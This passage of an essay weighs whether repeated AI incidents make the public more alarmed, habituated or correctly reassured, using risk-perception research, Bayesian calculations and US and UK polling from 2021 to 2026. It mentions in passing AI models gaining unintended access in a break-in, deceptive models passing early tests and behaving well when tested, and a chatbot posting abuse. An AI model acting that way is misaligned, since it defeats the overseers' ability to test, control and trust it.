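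According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), events that people dread or poorly understand have a high potential to affect even unrelated technologies, and distrust of those in charge does much to amplify risk.

Direct experience can raise or lower worry. Driving usually reassures people, while tornadoes and floods alarm them. Ordinary chatbot use is more like driving, since most sessions end without visible harm, but news of a break-in is more like hearing about a tornado. A person could therefore become calmer about the chatbot they use and more worried about AI in general, and a poll that asked only about "AI" might not show the difference.

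The model allows for both outcomes, so it can explain almost any reaction after the fact. The 2022 review calls it a conceptual framework, not a theory, and reports that some critics consider it impossible to test. A critique from the James Hutton Institute adds that the model has no benchmark for how much concern is right. Researchers can count Twitter mentions of the Zika virus, for example, but the model provides no way to judge how many would be too many. It is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for showing that repeated AI failures must make people more alert.

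### Alarm about the wrong risk

Even if exposure increases alarm, people may worry about the wrong thing. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor. In its 1984 review of the pesticide ethylene dibromide, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater, which the public feared, although it knew that leaded gasoline also exposed people to significant amounts of the chemical.

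Something similar could happen with AI. The online posts in the chatbot study include fears about invented news stories, false history and the collapse of traditional websites. These fears may be justified, but requiring companies to label AI-written news would not stop an AI system from escaping a test.

General distrust could still lead to useful safeguards. Three of the conclusions in the table above are about the people in charge and can apply to many hazards. Someone who came to distrust AI companies because of fake news has a reason to support outside inspections and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Those measures could also uncover a dangerous system that this person had never thought about.

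This reply works best for safeguards that check the organization people distrust. When the safeguard comes from that organization, distrust can make people refuse it. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led some parents to reject it, which raised the risk of disease for their children and others. Similarly, people who have learned to distrust AI companies might dismiss a company's accurate warning about its own model as advertising.

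### What this view predicts

If exposure makes people more alert, later AI incidents should move opinion at least as much as earlier ones of similar seriousness that received similar coverage. They should also remind people of the earlier incidents and lower their trust in AI companies other than the one involved.

A fair comparison of public reactions to two incidents has to account for people who were already worried. Suppose an early incident raises the share of worried people from 40% to 52%, and a similar one years later raises it from 70% to 76%. The later rise is half as large, but in each case one in five of the people who weren't already worried became worried (12 out of 60, then 6 out of 30), so the smaller rise would not show that the public had become harder to alarm.

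Signal value makes the prediction more specific. Incidents that reveal something new, or show that companies have less control than people thought, should have the largest effect. If AI break-ins become as familiar as train wrecks, and people believe they understand them, another one should add little concern, which would look like habituation. Pollsters could distinguish the two explanations by asking whether people think experts understand the danger and companies can control it. If signal value explains the weak reaction, confidence on both points should have risen.

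*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a study of genetically modified food by Frewer, Miles and Marsh. When media coverage of the risks increased, people saw the food as riskier and less beneficial. As coverage declined, their sense of the risk fell back, but they still saw fewer benefits at least a year after the first reports. If AI follows the same pattern, people polled a year after an incident could be no more worried than before it but still see fewer benefits in AI.

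## The view that lower alarm is correct learning

Someone who worries less about AI than they did in 2023 may have learned something. Many people once expected that AI would soon help to manipulate elections. That had not happened by September 2025, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They add that some harms from chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. Anyone who followed this evidence would have become less worried about elections and more worried about what chatbots do to vulnerable people.

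### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. They mention high public anxiety in many countries and don't claim that the public has become calmer, but their account explains why calm could be reasonable.

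A new technology affects the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organizations slowly rebuild their work around them. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks also arise mainly when people put it to use, so news of a laboratory achievement should change people's worry very little. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence about whether it can practice law.

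The essay also argues that organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. Suppose an owner tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system that takes instructions too literally would fail many tests like this before anyone trusted it with something dangerous.

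This argument has two weak points. First, a deceptive system could pass every early test and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals. Second, the owners of AI systems may be less careful than the argument assumes. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply by Scott Alexander and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. The reply describes how Grok, the chatbot on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Grok's owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied cautious institutions such as hospitals, while the least cautious users determine how fast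 AI spreads.

### Worry about earlier technologies

People have worried about new technologies many times before. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) gives novels, radio and smartphones as examples, and observes that people laugh at old panics while spending heavily on research into the current one. In Orben's account, public worry leads politicians to ask for research. Psychologists have no theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again, and their findings come too late to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

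Some commentators see the alarm about AI as a similar cycle. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote in September that safety fears had taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. If each of these alarms passed without a catastrophe, people might reasonably take the next one less seriously.

*Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, supports that inference. It argues that as a technology spreads, early concerns repeatedly turn out to be exaggerated and then wrong. Orben's account gives less support to the idea that people become calm by learning. In Orben's cycle, the evidence never settles the worry, and people become calm about radio because they have started worrying about something else. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how growing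 up with a technology affects whether people see it as a danger to the young. They make no claim about whether the technologies are harmful. Their work suggests that worry can also fade through a shifting baseline, whether or not it was justified, if each generation accepts whatever it grew up with.

A list of past panics is also a biased sample, because people remember the fears that now look silly. It leaves out dangers that worried people too little, such as smoking and leaded gasoline. Fears that novels or radio would corrupt their audience have little bearing on whether an AI system might break into a computer network. Orben asks psychologists to provide evidence sooner and to stop starting their research over with each new technology, but doesn't advise people to ignore their worries about it.

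### How much twenty quiet releases should reassure

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all probability estimates of AI catastrophe because there is no set of similar past events to base them on. Their case doesn't depend on a count of harmless AI models. A simple calculation still helps show what learning from a good record would look like and what it depends on.

Suppose a person thinks that every new model release has the same chance of causing serious harm, but doesn't know what that chance is. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 9) fits someone who reasons as if they had already seen ten releases, one of which did serious harm. The expected chance of serious harm at the next release is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Each quiet release adds one to the 9. After 20 quiet releases the expected chance is

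1/(1 + 29) = 1/30 ≈ 3.3%.

This person's worry about the next release should fall by about two thirds, through learning rather than habituation. If the twenty-first release did serious harm, their estimate of the danger would nearly double, to 2/31, or about 6.5%.

Even so, the person shouldn't stop worrying, because a small risk at each release adds up quickly if companies release models often. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next 20 releases does serious harm is 20/49, or about 41%.

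The calculation also depends on counting harms accurately. Someone who regards the suicides linked to chatbots as serious harm wouldn't call the record quiet, and a near miss that ended well by luck shouldn't count as proof of safety. Some harms are hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can usually tell what caused the harm when a vehicle fails, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users. If AI's harms are more like social media's, twenty releases could look quiet because nobody has been able to measure the damage.

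### When the same record says little about the next release

The calculation assumes that the twentieth model is no more dangerous than the first. Many people who fear AI believe instead that weak systems are harmless and that the danger begins when AI gains a particular ability, such as improving itself without human help.

Take someone who is undecided between two theories and gives them equal odds. One is that every release carries a 10% risk. The other is that releases carry no risk until AI reaches some unknown threshold of capability. If the first theory is true, the probability of 20 quiet releases is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If the second is true and the threshold still lies ahead, the probability is 1. After 20 quiet releases, the probability of the constant-risk theory is therefore

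0.12/(0.12 + 1) ≈ 0.11,

and the threshold theory has risen from 50% to 89%.

The person has good reason to think that the models released so far were safe. But they now mostly believe a theory under which the safety of those models doesn't indicate what happens past the threshold. They are like the patient in Alexander's story, who knew only that the doses already taken were safe.

A run of quiet releases can precede a dangerous one even without a sharp threshold. Alexander's group expects AI to improve continuously but very fast. They compare this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimeter away. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10 million at the first release and doubles with each new one. The first 20 releases then have about a 90% chance of all being quiet, but the twenty-first carries a risk of about 10%.

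| Theory of the risk | Chance of 20 quiet releases | Risk at release 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at every release | 12% | 10% |
| The same at every release but unknown, Beta(1, 9) | 31% | 3.3% |
| None until a threshold somewhere after release 20 | 100% | Depends on where the threshold is |
| None until a threshold, equally likely to be at any of the first 40 releases | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million at first, doubling each time | 90% | 10% |

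People who hold different theories can all learn correctly from the same record and still disagree about the next release. Someone who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the first 40 releases should grow more worried as quiet releases pass, because fewer possible places remain. For them, the risk at the next release rises from 2.5% at the start to 5% after 20 quiet ones.

### Whether future systems resemble past ones

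Calm is warranted only if future systems resemble past ones in whatever makes a system dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume this kind of resemblance, expecting AI to follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless there is specific evidence to the contrary.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability, meaning which tasks it can do, from its power to change the world around it. The paper argues that power depends on what people allow a system to do. On this view, a future model could be far more capable than today's and no more dangerous, provided people kept its access limited. The paper therefore rejects the idea of a critical point beyond which humans could no longer stay in control.

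The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's models gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend standard security practices, such as giving each system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does. The break-in shows that the controls at a leading AI company failed, though it doesn't refute that advice.

Alexander's group thinks more capable AI will eventually overcome such limits. In 2025 they predicted that AI would start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make arguments from past limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI system. For example, clinical trials of a new drug take years no matter how clever its designer is.

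In their 2025 essay on AGI, they concede that they could be wrong about how far self-improvement can go. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework was correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, and that he wasn't very worried about that possibility. But the condition matters a great deal to anyone who is reassured by the record so far, because the record might no longer apply after a discontinuity.

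AI could also resemble earlier technologies in some ways and differ in others. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, that the case for AI as normal technology seemed to fit much of the evidence, including ordinary economic growth and low unemployment. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal because they emerge in ways that even developers don't foresee. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Low unemployment is therefore little reassurance about the risk of cyberattacks.

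They also say the transition to advanced AI won't be smooth by default. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines until defenders caught up. A quiet period could therefore end badly even if AI is a normal technology.

### How to make the threshold theory testable

A good objection to the threshold theory is that a threshold nobody can observe could excuse any amount of alarm. After 20 quiet releases, a believer can say the threshold is at the thirtieth, and after 30 they can move it to the fiftieth. The calculation that raised the theory's probability to 89% relied on the same move, because it placed the threshold beyond everything that had already happened.

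Believers who commit in advance to where the threshold might be do less well. Suppose they began with equal odds on two theories, one in which the threshold was equally likely to be at any of the first 40 releases and one in which every release carried a 10% risk. Twenty quiet releases would raise the threshold theory from 50% to about 80%, and 40 would refute it. Their estimate of the risk at the next release would fall only from 6.25% at the start to about 6% after 20 quiet releases, so their worry about it should hardly have changed.

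The theory is testable only if its supporters name the dangerous capability and say how to measure it. Alexander's group has done part of this by giving dates for self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) plan to measure progress toward self-improvement by regularly testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents pass such tests and people still control them easily, people who believe in this threshold should become less worried.

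Waiting for the outcome could do great harm, though, so supporters should also say what people would see just before the threshold. They might predict that more capable models will get around the same set of controls more often. If the rate rises with each generation of models, people have reason for alarm before any disaster, but if it stays flat while capability grows a great deal, that would weaken the theory. Deceptive models could spoil this test by behaving well whenever they detect it, so testers would need an independent way to catch deception.

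Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of AI turning on humanity "speculative" because its true level may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers settled the question by taking further measurements of the asteroid's path, and would have learned nothing from the fact that it hadn't hit the Earth yet.

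The normal-technology view also needs tests, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They do offer some predictions, including that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They also plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and they accept that their view will face a harder test once that happens.

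Most people will never read the results of such tests. But if they have learned correctly from an uneventful record, polls with separate questions should show that they have become calmer about current AI but not much calmer about far more capable AI.

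## What repeated polls show since 2021

Pollsters rarely ask the same question about AI twice. For *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from studies between 2014 and 2023. They still found mixed evidence on whether attitudes were changing, and listed a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. Pollsters have repeated more questions since then, and the results now run from a year before ChatGPT's release to the summer of 2026.

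The longest American series comes from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup, working with Bentley University, has asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated several questions about harm and jobs. The online pollster YouGov has asked at least four times how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, beginning with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

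| Pollster | Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (Nov) | 38% (Dec) | 52% (Jul–Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (Jun) | 52% (Jun) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | | | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | | | 43% (Nov) | 36% (Dec) | 37% (Mar), 43% (Jun) | |
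| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | | | | | 44% (Apr) | 55% (Mar) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | | | | 64% (Aug) | | 71% (Jun) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce jobs over 10 years | | | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will decrease job opportunities | | | | | 56% (Apr) | 70% (Mar) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (workers only) | | | 24% (May) | | 21% (Apr) | 30% (Mar) |

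Pew worded its question differently in 2021. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. When Pew dropped the explanation in 2022, the result barely changed, so the wording probably mattered little, though the change could have hidden a small real shift in opinion.

YouGov's series is the weakest of these because its respondents are volunteers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such polls out of its comparison and mentions an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited sample, 3% agreed.

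YouGov also moved its extinction question, which it asked on its own in November 2023, into longer surveys that covered AI's effects on jobs and society. The other questions in those surveys may have affected people's answers, so some of the fall from 43% to 36% could come from the change in format. A later YouGov poll found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that is a different question, so the result can't extend the series.

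### The jump of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In a Pew survey two weeks later, 38% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, roughly the same share as a year earlier. By August 2023, that share had risen to 52%. The share who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%.

All three views can explain this jump. People react strongly to a stimulus at first, whether they later get used to it or become more alert to it. People who learn correctly from evidence would also have had reason to reconsider when they found that a computer could hold a conversation. Still, the jump shows that exposure can raise concern quickly across a whole population.

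The polls don't show which kind of exposure raised concern. In those eight months people tried chatbots, read about threatening messages from Bing's chatbot, and heard prominent researchers call for a pause on giant AI experiments. The timing is a small clue. ChatGPT was already getting attention when Pew did its December interviews, so whatever alarmed people probably came later or took time to reach them.

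### The lull

Pew's figure then stayed level for two years, while Gallup's fell. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put the share who saw more harm than good in AI at 31%, nine points lower than in 2023. Most of the change was among people over 30. The sample had 5,835 adults, so a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, said in PR Newswire's *New Report Shows Public Desire for Businesses to Speak Out* (2024) that concerns about harm had decreased as Americans became more familiar with AI. By 2026, however, more people called themselves knowledgeable about AI, and Gallup's harm figure was almost back at its 2023 level. Familiarity may still calm some people, but it can't have been the main influence on the national figure throughout.

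If habituation caused the lull, worry should have faded while people still rated the danger as high as before. The evidence from 2023 to 2024 suggests the opposite. When Gallup asked people to judge AI's harm and benefit, their answers became less negative, but negative feelings became more common in at least one survey. *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) reports that the share of Americans who said they were worried about AI rose from 32% to 37%, anxious from 23% to 28%, and scared from 19% to 23%.

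A milder judgment fits learning better than habituation, because people had spent a year with chatbots, and most had come to no harm and some had found them useful. The answers don't show which of these reasons mattered, since fewer people will choose "more harm than good" if they see less harm or if they see more good. If people were learning, they learned that some harms were smaller than they had feared, but their view of job losses didn't change. In both years 75% told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs.

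### The renewed rise

YouGov's figures were the first to change direction. According to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% were concerned about human extinction in a survey that ended in early December 2024, and the March 2025 figure was almost the same (YouGov, 2025). Between those two surveys, however, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 40%, and the share who wanted much more regulation rose from 34% to 41%. By the end of June, 47% expected a negative effect on society and 43% were concerned about extinction (YouGov, 2025). The six-point rise in concern about extinction since March is barely larger than the margin of error for a change between two polls of this size.

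Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded their increases over the following year. In Gallup's poll, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. In Quinnipiac's, the share who expected more harm than good in their own daily lives rose by 11 points, while the share who expected more good fell by four and the share with no opinion fell by seven. More of Quinnipiac's increase may therefore have come from people who had been undecided than from people who had been optimistic.

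The share of people who expect AI to reduce jobs rose in all three poll series that continued into 2026, with the largest increase in Quinnipiac's, at 14 points in under a year. Workers also became more worried about their own jobs, and a separate Gallup poll of workers found a similar increase in September.

YouGov's earlier figures on jobs don't fit this pattern. From July 2023 to June 2025, the share of workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI stayed at 34% or 35%. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Most of the increases in other polls came after June 2025, so job fears may have dipped and then risen again. Alternatively, YouGov's volunteers may differ from the workers other pollsters reach.

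The latest figures on the three general questions are almost the same as in 2023. Pew's is 52% in both years, YouGov's had returned to 43% by mid-2025, and Gallup's is 39%, compared with 40% in 2023. There is therefore little evidence that several years of AI news have left Americans less worried overall. But if each new event had made people more sensitive to the next, the second peak should have been higher than the first, and so far it isn't. Worry has clearly passed its 2023 level only on the questions about jobs.

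A person who learns from evidence would become calmer during quiet years and more worried after bad news, which is roughly the pattern in Gallup's series. Habituation can also produce a dip and a recovery if a new kind of event restores the response. Fear for jobs is a plausible candidate, but in 2023 three quarters of Americans already expected job losses, so the recovery may have come more from a familiar threat seeming closer than from a new one.

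The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain these increases. OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026, after Gallup, Quinnipiac and Pew had finished these surveys.

### Whether other countries followed the same course

The research company Ipsos has surveyed people in about 30 countries every year since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and have changed little since. The share of people who said that AI products made them nervous was 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), and 50% in 2026. The share who said they were excited was 51%, and many people said both.

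An international average can stay level while opinion in different countries diverges. In Britain, Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The share who were excited by them fell eight points in the last year, to 29%. Ipsos suggests that people may think AI isn't living up to the hype. If so, part of the change is disappointment rather than fear.

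The British government surveyed the public four times between 2021 and 2024. Government Transformation's *CDEI says public have mixed feelings about data and AI* reported that between 2022 and 2023, the share who had heard of AI rose from 89% to 95% and people became more pessimistic about its effect on society. The report on the fourth round, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), shows that the share who expected AI to have a positive impact on healthcare fell from 57% in 2022 to 51% in 2023 and was 52% in 2024. Optimism again fell after ChatGPT's release and then leveled off. The latest interviews took place in the summer of 2024, too early to show whether a second decline followed.

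DSIT also found that fewer people than in 2022 picked healthcare, policing and social care as areas where the government should manage AI carefully, and suggests that people may be growing more confident in how AI is governed within some public services. But respondents could choose only three areas, and more of them chose banking, self-driving cars and welfare benefits than before. Their answers show where they most want care, so we can't infer from them whether people want less care overall.

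Worry about particular uses can grow faster than worry about AI in general. *How do people feel about AI?*, a UK survey the Ada Lovelace Institute has run twice, found that concern about using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022–23 to 59% in the second round. That is a much larger change than either DSIT or Ipsos found, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison.

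Pew's international surveys have only begun to form a series. In spring 2025, Pew found that a median of 34% of people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries and finds that awareness has grown, as has concern in some places.

Regional differences limit what exposure alone can explain. Ipsos finds more enthusiasm in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Much of the news about AI reached all these places at about the same time, so people's reactions must have depended partly on what they already thought about technology, work and government.

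### Young and older Americans moved in opposite directions

Pew's level total since 2023 conceals large movements among age groups. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, as McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report them:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
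| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The first group is about a fifth of American adults and the second about a quarter, so the two changes almost cancel out. Each change is too large to be sampling error, because even with only 500 respondents per age group in each poll, the margin of error for a change would be about seven points.

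Pew's youngest group covers ages 18 to 29, so its members change from one poll to the next. Between 2023 and 2026, three of its 12 birth years were replaced. For this alone to raise concern by 13 points, concern among the newcomers would have had to be about 52 points higher than among the people they replaced. If 42% of those who left were more concerned than excited, 94% of those who joined would have had to be. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds.

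In 2021 the youngest adults were the least worried about AI, but by 2026 they were more worried than people aged 50 to 64. This change is a problem for the generational version of the shifting baseline, in which young people accept as normal whatever they grew up with, although the 2021 pattern fitted it.

Gallup also found growing concern among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that young adults have also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about how AI will affect patients' health.

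Jobs may be part of the reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys. Across the four age groups, expectations of job losses and general concern changed in the same order:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–26 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
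| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

If the two were unrelated, the orders would have only a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. But four groups are very few, and the same people answered both questions, so a sample that happened to include unusually gloomy young adults would push both figures up.

The decline among people aged 50 to 64 is the closest to the pattern expected from habituation. They became slightly more likely to expect job losses, yet their concern about AI dropped. There are other possible explanations. Someone aged 60 may expect to retire before the losses arrive, and may have become less worried about aspects of AI unrelated to work. The other polls also do not clearly confirm the decline. Gallup found that negative views of AI increased in every age group, and that people aged 45 to 59 became nine points more likely in a single year to expect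 job losses.

### The parties changed places

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The gap had closed by 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that this share rose among Democrats from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while among Republicans it fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, Roser reports.

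Democrats and Republicans encounter the same chatbots and hear about many of the same failures. If repeated exposure alone reduced or increased concern, concern should have moved in the same direction in both parties, though perhaps at different speeds.

Trust in the government offers a better explanation. In March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. Kasperson and colleagues argued that distrust of those in charge amplifies a risk, and the partisan figures fit that argument well. They can't prove it, because Pew's party figures for 2023 and 2025 don't show whether Republicans became less worried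 before or after the change of president.

The shifts by age and by party may also partly reflect the same change. Younger Americans lean Democratic, so a shift among young Democrats would appear in both sets of figures. Separating them would require figures broken down by age within each party.

Republican opinion may be changing direction again. In Gallup's 2026 survey, Republicans were still the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop in any party.

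### What level concern can mean

AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and people encountered it more often. The share of Americans who told Pew that they use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, Landymore reported in Futurism. Yet the share who were more concerned than excited was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Perhaps people made up their minds in 2023 and saw no reason to change, or nearly everyone inclined to worry was already worried, or people's idea of normal AI changed as the technology did.

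The age and party figures show that large groups changed their minds, but in opposite directions, so the total stayed level. This rules out the simplest version of the first explanation.

It is also unlikely that concern stopped rising because there was nobody left to persuade. Concern among people over 65 reached 61% in 2023, well above the national figure, and concern among young adults was still rising in 2026. But Pew's question measures whether people feel more concerned or more excited, not how strongly they feel. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now could give the same answer both times.

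Other polls do measure the strength of concern, and their results are mixed. In YouGov's polls, 18% were very concerned about human extinction in November 2023, 14% in March 2025 and 16% in June 2025. Between March and June 2025, the shares who were very concerned about faked videos, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by about five points. Concern may therefore have grown stronger, unnoticed by polls that don't measure strength, but there was no sign of this for extinction, the gravest risk, by mid-2025.

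A shifting baseline is the hardest explanation to test. Pew asks about "the increased use" of AI without specifying a starting point. In 2023 a respondent might have compared a chatbot with a search engine, and in 2026 the same person might compare an AI agent with the chatbot they have used for three years. If they find each step equally unsettling, they will give the same answer, even though their baseline in 2026 is much more advanced.

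A shifting baseline is less likely to affect answers to a question about a fixed outcome. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Pew respondents who said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose by seven points, while general concern rose by one. A shifting baseline would produce this gap, because people would expect more job losses without feeling more concerned overall. But the same figures would also appear if people had become more worried about jobs and less worried about other things. YouGov asks about another fixed outcome, the end of the human race, and concern about it was no higher in June 2025 than in November 2023.

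Some people may not worry more as AI becomes more capable because, like Narayanan and Kapoor, they don't think greater capability makes it more dangerous. Others may not have noticed the improvement. Gallup found that Americans rated AI's performance at several tasks only a little higher in 2026 than in 2023. Asking about the same described event in both years could have distinguished these groups from people whose baseline has shifted.

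### Asking the same people twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years fell by 1.4 points (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3, so average opinion hardly moved, if at all.

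Individual answers changed more than the average did. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Some people must have become more pessimistic and others less so, but part of the change is noise, because people often give slightly different answers to the same question even when their views haven't changed.

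These four months were also a poor test of the effect of exposure, because reported exposure didn't rise. The share who said they had used or interacted with AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in the first round to 16% in the second, and the share who had heard a great deal about AI fell from 27% to 23%. The survey shows that opinion can hold steady when people's reported contact with AI doesn't increase, but it can't show how the same people would respond to much more contact.

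Among the people interviewed twice, opposition to new data centers in their own area rose by 12.5 points (confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). In the full samples, the share who were strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. A general question about AI would not have shown this increase, because the people interviewed twice had barely changed their view of AI's effect on the country.

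## Whether familiarity lowers dread

When mad cow disease appeared in a handful of German cows in 2000, 85% of Germans called it a serious threat to public health. In Britain, where the disease had killed more than 100 people, only 40% did. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* attributes the difference to the 14 years that the British had lived with the disease. But the British had also had time to learn how small each person's risk was, so they may have been better informed rather than merely used to the disease.

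Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some hazards frighten people more than others. Their results help show what familiarity with AI could change and what it might not.

### Two dimensions of perceived risk

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study of 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and its members' families. The participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine qualities, such as how new the risk was, whether a person could control it and how much people dreaded it.

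Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, if participants thought people took a risk voluntarily, they usually also thought people understood it. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions, now called dread and unfamiliarity, summarized most of the differences among the hazards. Each hazard has a score on both, so researchers can plot all of them on a map.

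Nuclear power was in the far corner of the map. *Rating the Risks*, a follow-up by the same group, found that people rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded.

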